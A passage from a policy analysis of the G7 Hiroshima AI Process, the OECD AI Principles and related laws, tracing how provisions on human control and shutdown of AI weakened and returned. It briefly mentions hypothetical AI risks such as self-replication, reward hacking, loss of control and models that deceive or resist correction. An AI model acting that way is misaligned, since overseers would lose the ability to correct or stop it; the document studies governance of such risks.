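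This adds very little information about frontier risk. Of the 19 organisations that reported for the first time in 2026, only Cohere is a prominent developer of large general-purpose models. A transport operator can explain how it supervises its own AI tools, but it can't know whether the model behind them could help somebody make a weapon. The number of reports has therefore become a poor measure of how much the public knows about the most dangerous systems. Readers can search the OECD's list by keyword, country and reporting period, but not by role, so they have to work out for themselves which organisations are frontier developers.

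The new multiple-choice format could still make developers easier to compare, because they all choose from the same set of answers and can't respond with a link to their website instead. But multiple choice is much better suited to establishing whether a company has a practice than to showing whether the practice works, and the first version already did the former reasonably well.

Bogen and colleagues recommended different questions for different roles and a mixture of formats, and the OECD adopted both. They also asked for quantitative measures and for information on which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked, but the OECD's announcement of version 2.0 mentions neither. They suggested a separate, lighter form for organisations with limited capacity, instead of lowering expectations for everyone, but the OECD did not adopt it. Version 2.0 is probably better for comparing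 organisations. But without test results or audits, it is no better at showing how dangerous a frontier model is, and the turn towards smaller firms makes frontier developers' reports harder to find.

### Whether reporting changed what companies do

Companies that took part mostly describe benefits to their own organisation. Several told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. It also let them compare their practices with their peers'. Some used the report as a diplomatic signal that they accepted international norms. Others used it to prepare for regulation or reassure clients.

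These accounts are fairly believable because they are modest. A company that wanted to exaggerate would more likely have claimed that the exercise had made its models safer. But the accounts come from organisations that chose to report, and none of them describes a company adding a test or postponing a release because of the code. It is reasonable to expect better coordination to lead to such changes, since staff who know who is responsible for a risk are more likely to deal with it, but the accounts don't show that this has happened yet.

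Participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports because they thought it could penalise honesty and discourage organisations from taking part. According to Bogen and colleagues, University of Tokyo researchers who interviewed 11 participating organisations met the same resistance when they proposed a scoring system. The objection has some merit while nobody checks the answers, because a company that admitted a weakness would score lower than one that hid it. But a company with excellent safeguards gains little from its report if customers can't tell that the report is better than a competitor's. Verifying the answers would do more to resolve this than promising never to compare the reports.

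Even where a company does what the code asks, the code may not be the reason. Google's report describes a programme that rewards people for finding security weaknesses. This fits action 2 well, but the programme began in November 2010, long before the code. On its website, Anthropic links its certification under an international standard for managing AI to four sets of commitments, including the G7 code. Hersey noted that companies emphasised European legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. These overlapping demands would make it hard to trace a new safety practice at one of these companies to the G7 code.

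Repeated reports could eventually provide better evidence. About 16 organisations have reported in both 2025 and 2026, and the OECD plans to use reports submitted by 1 September 2026 in its next analysis. Researchers could look for practices that appear only in the later reports and ask the companies when and why they introduced them. They would have to allow for the new questions, since a company may not have mentioned an existing practice until it was asked.

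## Has the Hiroshima process changed laws and later policy?

Influence on governments is easier to check than influence on companies, because governments publish their laws. The table grades seven later texts. "Direct citation" means the text, or an official report behind it, names the Hiroshima process. "Similar wording" means the text shares distinctive phrases or provisions with the code. "No visible link" means the two share only common subjects.

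| Later text | Grade |
|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, revised May 2024 | Direct citation in the report behind the revision; weak resemblance in the principles |
| Japan's guidelines for business, April 2024 | Direct citation |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act, May 2025 | No citation by name, but a duty to follow "international norms" |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Similar wording, in places almost identical |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Similar provisions, with a link through the AI Act |
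| Californian and New York laws on frontier developers, 2025 | No visible link |
| Paris Call for AI safety and security, November 2026 | Direct citation |

### The OECD's revision of 2024

The revision grew out of the OECD's 2024 report on how adherents were implementing the principles. OECD staff sent out the report's questionnaire in December 2023, as the G7 was completing the Hiroshima package. The OECD acknowledges in the report that the questions about the opportunities and risks of advanced AI came from a questionnaire Japan had circulated to the G7 in summer 2023.

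Few governments answered the questions. Seventeen of the 46 adherents picked their top five opportunities, and a note under the chart of risks gives only seven respondents, though that may be a misprint for seventeen. The governments that replied worried most about disinformation and threats to cybersecurity. Several adherents thought the principles might not be enough without regulation, and one wanted more work on whether the principles could deal with the risks of frontier systems.

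The staff then proposed changes on five subjects:

- misinformation and disinformation
- misuse, whether intentional or not
- the information that AI actors should provide
- ways of dealing with harmful or undesired behaviour by a system
- responsible business conduct, including cooperation with suppliers and users.

The first three overlap with the Hiroshima code, but this is weak evidence that the G7 supplied any of the content. After a year of public argument about chatbots and fake images, anyone revising a text on AI would have thought of those three, and other OECD standards already covered responsible business conduct.

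The most important safety change to the OECD's AI principles in 2024 was the provision on overriding, repairing or shutting down dangerous systems. It could not have been copied from the Hiroshima code, which has no such action, and is closer to the principle of controllability that Japan proposed in 2016. Even so, *Evolving with innovation*, a post on the OECD's website, describes the updated principles as addressing tangible risks such as cyberattacks, misuse and privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios".

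### Japan's guidelines and its AI Promotion Act

Japan used the G7 texts at home almost immediately. In April 2024, MIC and the economy ministry published AI guidelines for business, which reproduce the Hiroshima principles for companies that work with advanced AI. In the guidelines, the ministries repeat the G7's request that developers follow the code. The guidelines are voluntary, so they create no legal duty to do so.

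The AI Promotion Act, which Japan's parliament passed on 28 May 2025, is mostly about research, skills and the use of AI. It set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires a national plan. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give advice to those responsible, but the Act has no fines for developers.

Article 13, the most relevant provision, requires the government to prepare guidelines in keeping with the intent of "international norms", which the Act does not name. The most likely candidates are the Hiroshima texts, which Japan led the work on, and the OECD AI Principles, which it has signed. Because the wording is open, the government can also follow newer norms without amending the law. It issued the guidelines in December 2025, again in non-binding form. International soft law has thus created a legal duty for the Japanese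 government to write guidelines, but no legal duty for the companies that build AI.

### The European Union's AI Act and code of practice

The best evidence that the Hiroshima code affected a law is recital 110 of the EU's AI Act. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts to interpret it, but they do not create duties. This one lists risks from general-purpose models, which it attributes to "international approaches". The risks appear in the same order as in action 1 of the Hiroshima code, and often in the same words: weapons, cyberattacks, tool use and critical infrastructure, self-replication, discrimination, threats to democracy, and a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

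Several of these risks were already in the White House commitments of July 2023, but the G7 added critical infrastructure, threats to democracy and chain reactions, and the recital includes all three. The timing also fits, since the EU's negotiators reached political agreement on the Act less than six weeks after the G7 published the code on 30 October 2023. They most likely took the list from the G7 text, which the Commission had just helped to negotiate, though Commission officials may have supplied the same list to both negotiations. Either way, the Commission was wrong, at least about the recitals, when it gave assurances that October that the G7 principles would have "no impact" on the Act.

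The legislators also added a risk the G7 had covered only in part, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This means a model might pursue something its developers did not want, and they might be unable to correct it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, and companies can sign it to show how they meet their duties under the Act. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also decide in advance what level of risk they would accept, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are within that level. The G7 made no comparable request. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding, and the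 Commission can fine companies that breach them.

The two codes share many other subjects, including outside testing, security for model weights and incident reporting. But by 2025 the leading companies' own safety policies also covered these subjects, so the overlap alone is weak evidence of influence. The Act provides stronger evidence, because it requires the EU's codes of practice to take account of "international approaches", the same phrase that introduces the risks in recital 110.

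### American state laws

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December. Both laws require the largest developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, while New York gives them 72 hours. Developers that break the California law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

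Much of this corresponds to actions 3 to 6 of the Hiroshima code, which cover public reports, incidents, risk policies and security. But the wording of the Californian law suggests other sources. Developers must describe how they protect "unreleased model weights", a phrase also used in the White House commitments. The law's definition of an AI model, with its "explicit or implicit objectives", closely follows the OECD's revised definition of an AI system. Californian legislators could also draw on the companies' published safety policies and make compulsory what several companies were already doing.

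The Hiroshima code may have helped indirectly by getting companies used to such disclosures. There is no good way to test that, because the same companies had made nearly the same promises to the White House three months before the G7 finished its code.

### What joining the Friends Group involves

Japan has tried to spread the Hiroshima texts beyond the G7 mainly through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group. Kishida announced the group in May 2024 alongside the OECD's ministerial meeting, with about 49 countries and regions, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. MIC's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) put the membership at 57 countries and one region in October 2025, and its *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) put it at 66 by March 2026. A Partners'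 Community of 38 companies and organisations works with these governments. CAIDP is a member, so it isn't a wholly detached observer of the process.

The Friends Group is larger than the OECD's list of adherents, but joining it requires much less. Members support the "spirit" of the Hiroshima process, and the group's *Action Plan 2026* is to be carried out "on a voluntary basis" (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). When the group launched, members planned to work on implementing the principles and the code. Member governments do not have to pass a law, adopt the code as national policy or ask their companies to report, and the plan has no procedure for checking what members do.

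The activities in the plan are mostly workshops, seminars, courses and web pages. The plan lists public bodies from only four countries, Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt, among the leaders of the governance work. Many entries from companies describe things they already do. Anthropic's, for example, lists its transparency website, its research on how people use AI, its safety policy and its reports on the Hiroshima code.

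Two of the entries could have more effect. Singapore and Japan plan to map the Hiroshima code against the AI guide of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, which could bring some of the code's content into the region's guidance. SaferAI, a European non-profit, planned a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI. No other entry is devoted to the kind of danger the code lists first.

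About half the members attended the Tokyo meeting in March 2026 at which Japan announced the plan. Nine countries took part at ministerial level, four of them from Southeast Asia, and Japan was the only G7 country among them. This suggests that the group matters more to Japan's relations with Asia and with smaller countries than to the G7's work on frontier AI. Most members have no frontier developers to apply the code to, but they do buy and use AI. The OECD and the World Bank, which co-hosted the meeting, can help them write policies for that.

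### From monitoring to adoption in the G7

Italy's presidency in 2024 focused on how to check that developers were following the code. At Trento in March, G7 ministers devoted an annex to the Hiroshima process and, in a passage quoted by CAIDP, pledged to "identify, develop, and introduce appropriate tools and mechanisms for monitoring" how organisations apply the code. At Apulia in June, the leaders reaffirmed their support for a reporting framework. At Cernobbio in October, the ministers wrote that they had "discussed the findings from the pilot phase".

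Under Canada in 2025, the G7's emphasis shifted toward AI adoption. The leaders' statement from Kananaskis that June was titled "AI for Prosperity", and its main product was a roadmap for getting businesses to adopt AI. The roadmap included a plan to "leverage the outcomes of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) to foster trust". Ministers meeting in Montréal in December credited the reporting framework with "facilitating user trust by reinforcing accountability" and noted "the interest in its continued uptake". They also asked the OECD to make companies' reports easier to understand and issued a statement on a toolkit to help small firms adopt AI.

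The G7 asked for the framework in order to monitor developers, but less than two years later its ministers valued it as a way to reassure customers. One report can do both, but a clear report may reassure customers even if nobody has verified it. A G7 that mostly wants adoption therefore has less reason to pay for verification.

France's presidency in 2026 began with a similar emphasis. The leaders' working lunch on AI at Evian on 17 June was about ensuring "safe, rapid and efficient" adoption, according to its title in *Ｇ７エビアン・サミット-３日目-* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2026, translated). By October the G7 had returned to risk. Its digital ministers' meeting that month had only two subjects, AI security and the protection of young people online, as 春夏冬 reported. CAIDP includes France among the presidencies that reaffirmed the Hiroshima process but quotes no French text to support this.

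The G7's emphasis moved from risk to adoption and growth, most clearly in 2025, and then moved partly back. Each presidency from Italy to Canada still cited the Hiroshima process, which was easy because a voluntary code can support a policy of either caution or growth.

### Takaichi's policy as prime minister

Takaichi, who had presented the eight principles at Takamatsu as a minister, became prime minister in October 2025. In *Message by Sanae Takaichi, Prime Minister of Japan*, Takaichi (2026) linked the Hiroshima process to her own earlier work. She told the Friends Group that she had proposed international discussions on development principles in 2016, and that Japan had gone on to launch the process and help develop "the first international norms for generative AI". She did not mention the American commitments that supplied most of the code's safety content, as one might expect in a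 welcome speech. She also called AI "a cornerstone of our national growth strategy".

Prime Minister Takaichi's government has supported the process mainly through diplomacy. In a video message in February 2026, she promised to extend the Friends Group to more countries, including those of the Global South (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Video Message by Prime Minister TAKAICHI at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). She also said Japan intended to host an AI summit "at the earliest opportunity" (Takaichi, *Video Message from Prime Minister Takaichi for AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

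Takaichi's domestic AI policy is mainly about investment. On 10 July 2026 the government settled the draft of its second national AI plan, which promotes robots, AI for particular industries, and AI for defence and cybersecurity. But Takaichi also announced that the government would review the AI Promotion Act and strengthen Japan's AI Safety Institute so that the state could evaluate powerful AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *人工知能戦略本部*). Such evaluations could do more for safety than another round of voluntary reports, since officials who can test a model don't have to rely on its developer's description. In these remarks, Takaichi gave the misuse of AI in cyberattacks as an example of the new risks, but she did not mention the Hiroshima process.

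She spoke more directly about control on 9 November, when she joined an online meeting hosted by the French government and named cyberattacks and loss of control as new security challenges, according to Jiji Press in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). The French presidency published the meeting's declaration as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories credit five earlier efforts with laying the groundwork for cooperation, listing the Hiroshima process first. The others include the safety commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

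The Paris Call is firmer than the Hiroshima code on several points. Developers promise to build in ways to shut down the models they control, including models still in training or used only by their own staff. Governments commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also want a common framework for evaluating frontier models that covers loss of control, among other risks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed, but Google is not on the published lists.

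Japan seems to have signed the Paris declaration slightly late. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, not including Japan, and notes that the list was still being updated. The Dutch government's copy from the next day, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone. The longer list still doesn't include the United States, Germany or Italy, which had all accepted the Hiroshima code.

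## What weakened and what strengthened the safety content?

In the Paris Call of November 2026, developers promised to build in ways to shut down the models they control. Japan's draft guidelines of 2017 had already mentioned stopping, disconnecting and repairing AI systems, though in much milder terms. Between those dates, human control almost vanished from the international texts and then returned, so the wording on this point shows fairly well what weakened or strengthened the safety content.

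The table follows the idea from 2016 to 2024. The quotations come from the handout by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the English version of the 2017 draft in Tsuchiya's slides, the OECD's 2019 text, the G20's copy, the G7's code and the OECD's current text. The OECD has two rows for 2024 because it changed two provisions.

| Text | Words on human control | Who should act | Verb and detail | Who checks |
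|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takamatsu proposal, 2016 | "Ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans" | Developers, by implication | Strong verb, no detail | Nobody |
| Japan's draft guidelines, 2017 | "Pay attention to the controllability of AI systems" | Developers | Weak verb, with a detailed explanation | Nobody |
| OECD AI Principles, 2019 | Safeguards "such as capacity for human determination" | All AI actors | "Should implement", but control is only an example | A committee reports on governments, not on developers |
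| G20 AI Principles, 2019 | The same | AI actors, without a definition | The same | Nobody |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Risks from models "making copies of themselves" and from "the capacity to control physical systems" | Developers of the most advanced AI | "Commit to devote attention"; specific dangers, but no duty to be able to stop a system | Since 2025, developers publish reports that nobody verifies |
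| OECD, 2024, principle on human rights | "Capacity for human agency and oversight" | All AI actors | "Should implement", again as an example | As in 2019 |
| OECD, 2024, principle on safety | Systems "can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" | Nobody by name | "Should be in place, as appropriate"; three specific remedies | As in 2019 |

### How far the wording was diluted

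The wording on control became weaker across the first three rows. "Ensuring" became "pay attention to", and then control was no longer a principle. Even the 2016 handout, though firmly worded, stated only that humans must be able to control the system, without explaining how.

The explanation beneath the principle in the 2017 draft is much more useful on this point than the mild headline. In it, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications wrote that developers should try to assess the risk of losing control before people use a system, and should check that the system is both formally consistent and sound in substance. A footnote gives two examples of what could go wrong: reward hacking, and unintended behaviour that appears as a system keeps learning in use. The ministry also wrote that developers should consider whether supervision, and measures such as stopping or disconnecting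 the system, would be effective. No later text in the table addresses effectiveness so directly.

However, the draft suggests that developers test for controllability in a laboratory or another closed space, but the guidelines did not apply to work in closed spaces. A developer could argue that the duty began only when it connected the system to a network, although the best time to test would have passed by then.

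In 2019 the OECD reduced control to one example of a safeguard, introduced by the words "such as". An AI actor could therefore leave out human determination and still follow the principle if it provided some other safeguard. The OECD's definition of a system's lifecycle recognised that somebody might decide to retire a system at any point during its operation, but it did not oblige anybody to make retirement possible. However, the OECD also extended responsibilities to a wider group of people and added a committee that had to report on what governments did.

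The verb in the Hiroshima code is hardly firmer than Japan's in 2017, since "devote attention to" and "pay attention to" mean nearly the same thing. But the code is much more specific about dangers. It names self-replication, for example, which would make a model harder to control because shutting down one copy achieves little if others are running elsewhere. The G7 did not include the obvious remedy, a reliable way to stop the system.

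The OECD remedied the earlier weakening of the safety content when it revised its principles in May 2024. The new provision applies to systems that risk causing "undue harm" and also to those that merely "exhibit undesired behaviour", so an operator need not wait for evidence of danger. The revision also restored the verb "ensure". Mechanisms should be in place "to ensure" that people can override, repair or decommission such systems.

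Yet the provision has weaknesses. It does not say who should build the mechanisms, although the Council elsewhere calls on all AI actors to implement the principles according to their roles. It also doesn't mention humans. The background note explains that the Council meant systems to be overridden "by human interaction", but someone who read only the principle could conclude that one AI system may be left to shut down another. In its press release, the OECD promised "robust mechanisms and safeguards", but the provision doesn't call the mechanisms robust and qualifies them with "as appropriate".

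The safety content weakened between 2016 and 2019, but not over the whole period to 2024. The 2024 provision uses a slightly weaker verb than the handout, but it states the duty far more clearly and is backed by a committee. Checking has improved least. Governments never gave an outside body the job of finding out whether a developer could actually stop its system.

### What made the wording weaker

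**Fear of burdening research** is the best-supported explanation, because the verb changed in Tokyo, before other governments negotiated over the text. Japan's advisers promised to avoid an excessive burden on developers, and some of them had argued for restraint. In its later AI guidelines for business, the Japanese government said that laws lag behind a technology that develops so quickly, and that detailed obligations "might inhibit innovations". It said it had drawn up the guidelines for developers on this understanding.

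A footnote in the 2017 draft shows that soft wording also had an advantage for safety. The advisers disagreed about whether the guidelines should cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. A minority wanted to leave it out, arguing that AGI was a distant prospect and that including it could restrict the freedom of research. Most members wanted to include it, partly because the guidelines would not be binding. They also argued that people feared AGI would create wider risks than existing systems and would not trust AI if the guidelines ignored those fears.

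The majority won, so the draft could cover any AGI that changed its own outputs or programs, for instance by learning. The minority would have had a much better case if the duties had been binding, since nobody could have known what they would mean for a technology that did not exist. Japan therefore gave up binding duties and kept a scope that included the systems most likely to escape control. Whether this was a good exchange depends on what governments did with the text afterwards, and at the OECD they kept neither the broad definition nor the principle of controllability.

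**The need for consensus** probably mattered too, but there is less direct evidence for it. Nobody has published the 2019 drafts with each government's comments, and the controllability principle may have disappeared because few people pressed for it, not because anyone objected.

In the report that proposed the 2024 revision, the OECD described a need for mechanisms to make sure that people could override, repair or decommission dangerous systems "as needed". The Council adopted nearly the same words, but added "safely" and "as appropriate". Adding "safely" is sensible, because abruptly switching off a system that runs a power grid, for example, could do more harm than leaving it on. Governments add phrases like "as appropriate" when they want to keep their options open. But the report summarises the proposed change without quoting a draft, so that phrase may have been there from the start.

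**Wider membership** changed the wording surprisingly little. China, Russia, India and the other G20 members accepted the OECD's provision on human determination word for word, so a larger and more varied group does not always produce a weaker text. The G20 version did lose the definitions and the monitoring, and the G20 only took note of the advice to governments. The OECD may have already made its text bland enough for anyone to accept, but it was writing for its own members and any other country that wished to sign, and there is no sign that it softened this provision with the G20 in mind.

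**Room for national approaches** made the code's implementation less uniform, but it also removed a reason to object to specific content. The G7 let each jurisdiction implement the actions in its own way, so the United States could accept a list of dangerous capabilities without promising that Congress would legislate on them, and the EU could accept it without reopening the AI Act. The OECD similarly argues in *Evolving with innovation* that because its own principles are non-binding, governments can adapt them to national circumstances "at a manageable pace". But a pace that is manageable for a ministry may be far too slow to keep the technology under human control.

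**Voluntary reporting** weakened the safety content by determining which parts of the code companies had to discuss. The first questionnaire did not mention self-replication, so a company could complete it without addressing one of the few items in the code that bear directly on control. Reporting cannot explain the code's weak wording, because the OECD designed the questionnaire after the code was written.

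### What made it stronger

Generative AI changed which dangers governments were willing to discuss. In 2016 the OECD restricted its forum to AI for specific tasks. By 2023, millions of people were using systems that could write software and answer questions on almost any subject, and more capable systems no longer seemed remote.

The best evidence of what shaped the provision on human control is one paragraph in the OECD's 2024 report. To justify the provision on stopping dangerous systems, the report cites discussions about "humans losing control over AI systems". It describes this as a key topic at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 that was expected to come up again at the summits in South Korea and France. The paragraph does not mention Japan's principle of controllability or the Hiroshima code. The provision resembles Japan's proposal, particularly the 2017 explanation, which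 also named repair as a remedy, but the OECD gave the more recent discussions as its reason.

This makes it odd that the OECD, in its website post on the revision, described the risks as tangible and not hypothetical. Loss of control was still largely hypothetical in May 2024, at least in the severe form discussed at the summit, and the OECD had just added a provision because of it. Perhaps the OECD was describing the principles as a whole. Adherents were certainly more worried about disinformation, and the other additions reflect that. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) counts three new provisions, two on false information and only one on the means to stop a system.

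The same revision moved traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle. The safety principle seems to have lost most of its content, but the duties remain under accountability, and the OECD expanded the one on risk management to include cooperation with suppliers and users. The move mostly affects statistics. Giardini and Fritz match 74 kinds of regulatory requirement to the OECD's principles. After they adjusted for the move, the share under accountability rose to 32 per cent and the share under safety fell, although no country had changed its law.

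#### Commitments that governments could borrow

The G7 could be specific in 2023 because leading companies had already made specific commitments. G7 officials could copy the phrases on self-replication and physical systems from the White House commitments without seven governments and the EU first having to agree on which dangers were credible. It would also have been hard to argue that the tests were impossible or too expensive once Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had promised to carry them out.

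The G7 governments asked developers to consider the risks of self-replication and weapons "as appropriate", in a list that also includes bias and breaches of privacy, and gave no opinion on how likely any of these risks was. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* reads too much into the items on self-replication and weapons when it takes them as a "tacit endorsement" of the view that AI may threaten humanity's existence.

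Borrowing from the American commitments also weakened the code's safety content. Those commitments contain nothing about being able to override or shut down a model, and the Hiroshima code has almost exactly the same gap, most likely because the G7 started from a list without this item and had little time to look for omissions. Japan, which chaired the talks, had raised the subject in 2016 and was well placed to notice the gap. There is no record of it asking for a shutdown provision in 2023, though the negotiations were private.

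#### Staff, deadlines and reports

An organisation with permanent staff and a duty to review its texts has more chances to repair them. Three of the texts in the table were open to improvement after generative AI arrived:

| Text | Provision for review | Change to the wording on control |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Report to the Council within five years | Revised in May 2024 |
| G20 AI Principles | None | None |
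| Hiroshima code | Review "as necessary", with no date | None |

Three cases are far from proof, and the texts differ in other ways. The code was also new in 2024, so there was less reason to reopen it that year. At the OECD, however, the five-year report was due in May 2024. Staff sent governments a questionnaire in December 2023, a month after the British summit, and the Council could act on the conclusions at a meeting already planned. If the summit had taken place in 2021, the OECD might have waited much longer to respond.

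The deadline was only part of the reason. The OECD had changed its definition of an AI system in November 2023, six months before the report was due, because its Digital Policy Committee saw an opportunity. The committee had also approved two earlier reports on implementation, in 2021 and 2023. This suggests that the staff and the committee matter at least as much as the deadline in the text. They can also help a body without its own staff, as they did when the G7 needed a reporting framework.

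The Council has since loosened its own reporting timetable. In 2019 it asked for a report within five years and "regularly thereafter". The current text requires one within five years of the revision, so by May 2029, and then "at least every ten years". The committee may report sooner. But ten years is nearly as long as the period since the Takamatsu meeting, and a provision on control could easily become obsolete if it went that long without review.

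Public reports have strengthened the content least so far. The OECD's reports on governments mostly list initiatives that governments have described themselves, and the companies' reports have not led the G7 to change the code. Japan's 2017 guidelines got even less attention. The OECD's database entry for them, *AI R&D Guidelines*, last updated in May 2023, has "No" under "Evaluated". The companies' reports have some potential, because a few describe outside tests for scheming or thresholds for models that deceive people. If the OECD asked every developer how it would stop a model that resisted correction, and whether anyone had tested the method, readers would at least know which companies had an answer.

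### Would governments have adopted a firmer text?

Governments were able to agree on a binding AI text, but only later and in a different form. The Council of Europe opened its treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, more than five years after the OECD adopted its principles and about ten months after the G7 finished its code. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly calls it the first international treaty of its kind. The treaty is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it doesn't show that governments would have accepted binding rules on dangerous capabilities or shutdown. Japan would have had no chance of a treaty in 2016, when its partners did not adopt even a voluntary list.

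A non-binding text could probably have been firmer about control. In 2019 the OECD Council agreed that AI actors "should ensure traceability" of data, processes and decisions, as appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art. Traceability can be expensive, because a developer has to keep records throughout a system's life. A way to switch off the system would have cost most developers less in 2019, when few AI systems acted with much independence. Governments accepted "ensure" for traceability, with those qualifications, so they could probably have accepted it for an off switch too. The obstacle seems to have been a lack of interest more than resistance.

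The same is probably true of the Hiroshima code. All seven G7 countries belong to the OECD, and in May 2024, only six months after they issued the code, they joined the consensus on the provision for overriding and decommissioning systems. The British summit, which opened two days after the code came out, may have changed their views. But it is hard to believe that any of them would have blocked a similar sentence in October 2023 if it had included the usual "as appropriate".

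Companies might have been more reluctant, because a promise to be able to shut down a model is hard to keep for a developer that lets anyone download the weights. The G7 could have limited the promise to models that a developer still controls, as the Paris Call did in 2026. The published lists of the Call's supporters include OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google or the American government. This suggests that by then a firmer text could attract some important developers but would lose others.

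Outside inspection would have been much harder to agree on than a shutdown provision. The White House described the companies' promises as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation on the same subjects took effect. The promises gave other governments no right to examine an American model. In 2023 the G7 members could not agree on who should monitor a voluntary code. An inspector would also have needed access to the models, staff able to test them, and an agreed standard for what counts as being under control. None of these existed that October in a form that all the members shared.

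## What does this path show about how safety norms spread?

Japan's idea of international AI principles reached the OECD within three years and the G20 a few weeks later. Japan's principle of controllability disappeared in 2019 and came back in 2024, for reasons that had little to do with Japan. Political scientists have several theories of norm diffusion, the spread of a standard of behaviour from one government or organisation to others. A good theory should explain both the quick spread of the principles and the disappearance and return of controllability. This section tests three theories, all of which predate ChatGPT and so could not have been tailored to this case.

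### Emergence, cascade and internalisation

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of a norm into three stages. A norm emerges when "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong views on how others should behave, win over some governments, usually by working through an organisation. Once enough governments agree, the norm cascades, and others adopt it quickly, even without pressure at home, because they want to belong and want their peers to think well of them. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Votes for women followed this pattern, with the first twenty states taking more than eighty years to adopt them and some 48 more following in the next twenty years.

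The beginning of the Japanese case fits Finnemore and Sikkink's account well. Takaichi and MIC's officials promoted the idea, first through the G7 and then through the OECD. Finnemore and Sikkink add that an organisation with other purposes can change a norm considerably. The OECD, which works mostly on economic and social policy, added passages on growth, well-being and labour rights and dropped the principle of controllability.

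The theory explains motives less well. Finnemore and Sikkink mostly attribute norm entrepreneurs' actions to empathy, altruism and belief in the cause, whereas MIC also wanted AI to succeed commercially. Status may have mattered too. Finnemore and Sikkink cite Amy Gurowitz's argument that Japan accepted international norms on refugees more readily than Germany because it felt insecure about its political leadership. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a white paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives a similar explanation for AI, which is that Japan tries to make other countries' rules compatible because it cannot set standards through market power, as the United States can, or drive global standardisation like the EU.

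A norm cascade is easier to test for. Finnemore and Sikkink report that tipping rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted a norm, or about 64 countries today. The OECD principles had 42 adherents in May 2019. Six years later they had 48 countries and the EU, so adoption was neither near the threshold nor speeding up. The Friends Group has just passed a third, with 66 members, but its members have endorsed only the "spirit" of the Hiroshima process.

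A much vaguer norm, that AI should be used ethically, has spread almost everywhere. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) found it in 68 of 74 national strategies. Explainability and reliability became more common after 2020, which is consistent with the OECD principles having had an influence but doesn't show that they were the cause.

Finnemore and Sikkink cite other scholars' view that clear, specific norms are more likely to be effective. Vague norms may still spread further, because a government can endorse ethical AI without changing what it does. The main exception is the OECD's definition of an AI system, which is precise and still entered European law.

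Which countries adopt a norm also matters more for frontier safety than how many do. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. For a ban on land mines, the critical states were those that made or used mines. For the most capable AI, they are above all the United States and China. The United States accepted the Hiroshima code, but China did not take part, so even a rapid cascade among countries that only buy AI would leave a large gap.

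An idea that Finnemore and Sikkink take from other research may explain why controllability faded and returned. Norms against bodily harm to vulnerable people spread best when the chain from cause to harm is short. In 2019 the chain from an AI system to a catastrophe seemed long and speculative, and ChatGPT made it seem shorter. This explanation is plausible, but it comes after the fact. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has a theory of when tipping will occur, and nobody could have used theirs in 2019 to predict a shutdown provision in 2024.

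### Adaptation to local needs

In *How Ideas Spread*, Acharya (2004) focuses on the people who receive a norm rather than those who promote it. He studied the Southeast Asian group ASEAN in the 1990s, when its members accepted a European idea about common security after reworking it into regular dialogues that suited them, but largely rejected a proposal to relax their rule against interfering in one another's affairs. Acharya calls this reworking "localisation". Local supporters attach the foreign idea to something people already accept ("grafting") and remove what doesn't fit ("pruning"). He expects localisation where existing norms are strong but no longer sufficient, where credible insiders support the idea, and where adopting it can improve the standing of existing institutions.

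This theory describes the OECD's handling of Japan's proposal quite well. Wyckoff and Carblanc were credible insiders. The OECD grafted AI onto a type of document it had used for privacy since 1980, and it pruned MIC's idea of AI networking, which meant little outside the ministry. But applying the theory here stretches it, because it concerns ideas that come from outside, and Japan was already an OECD member.

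The code's later use is better evidence of how norms spread. The EU put the code's list of risks into a recital of a binding law, while Japan put the Hiroshima principles into voluntary guidelines for business. CSIS suggests that guidelines may work in Japan because most companies there comply with them as part of the usual relationship between government and industry. The same guidelines would have less effect in a country without that relationship.

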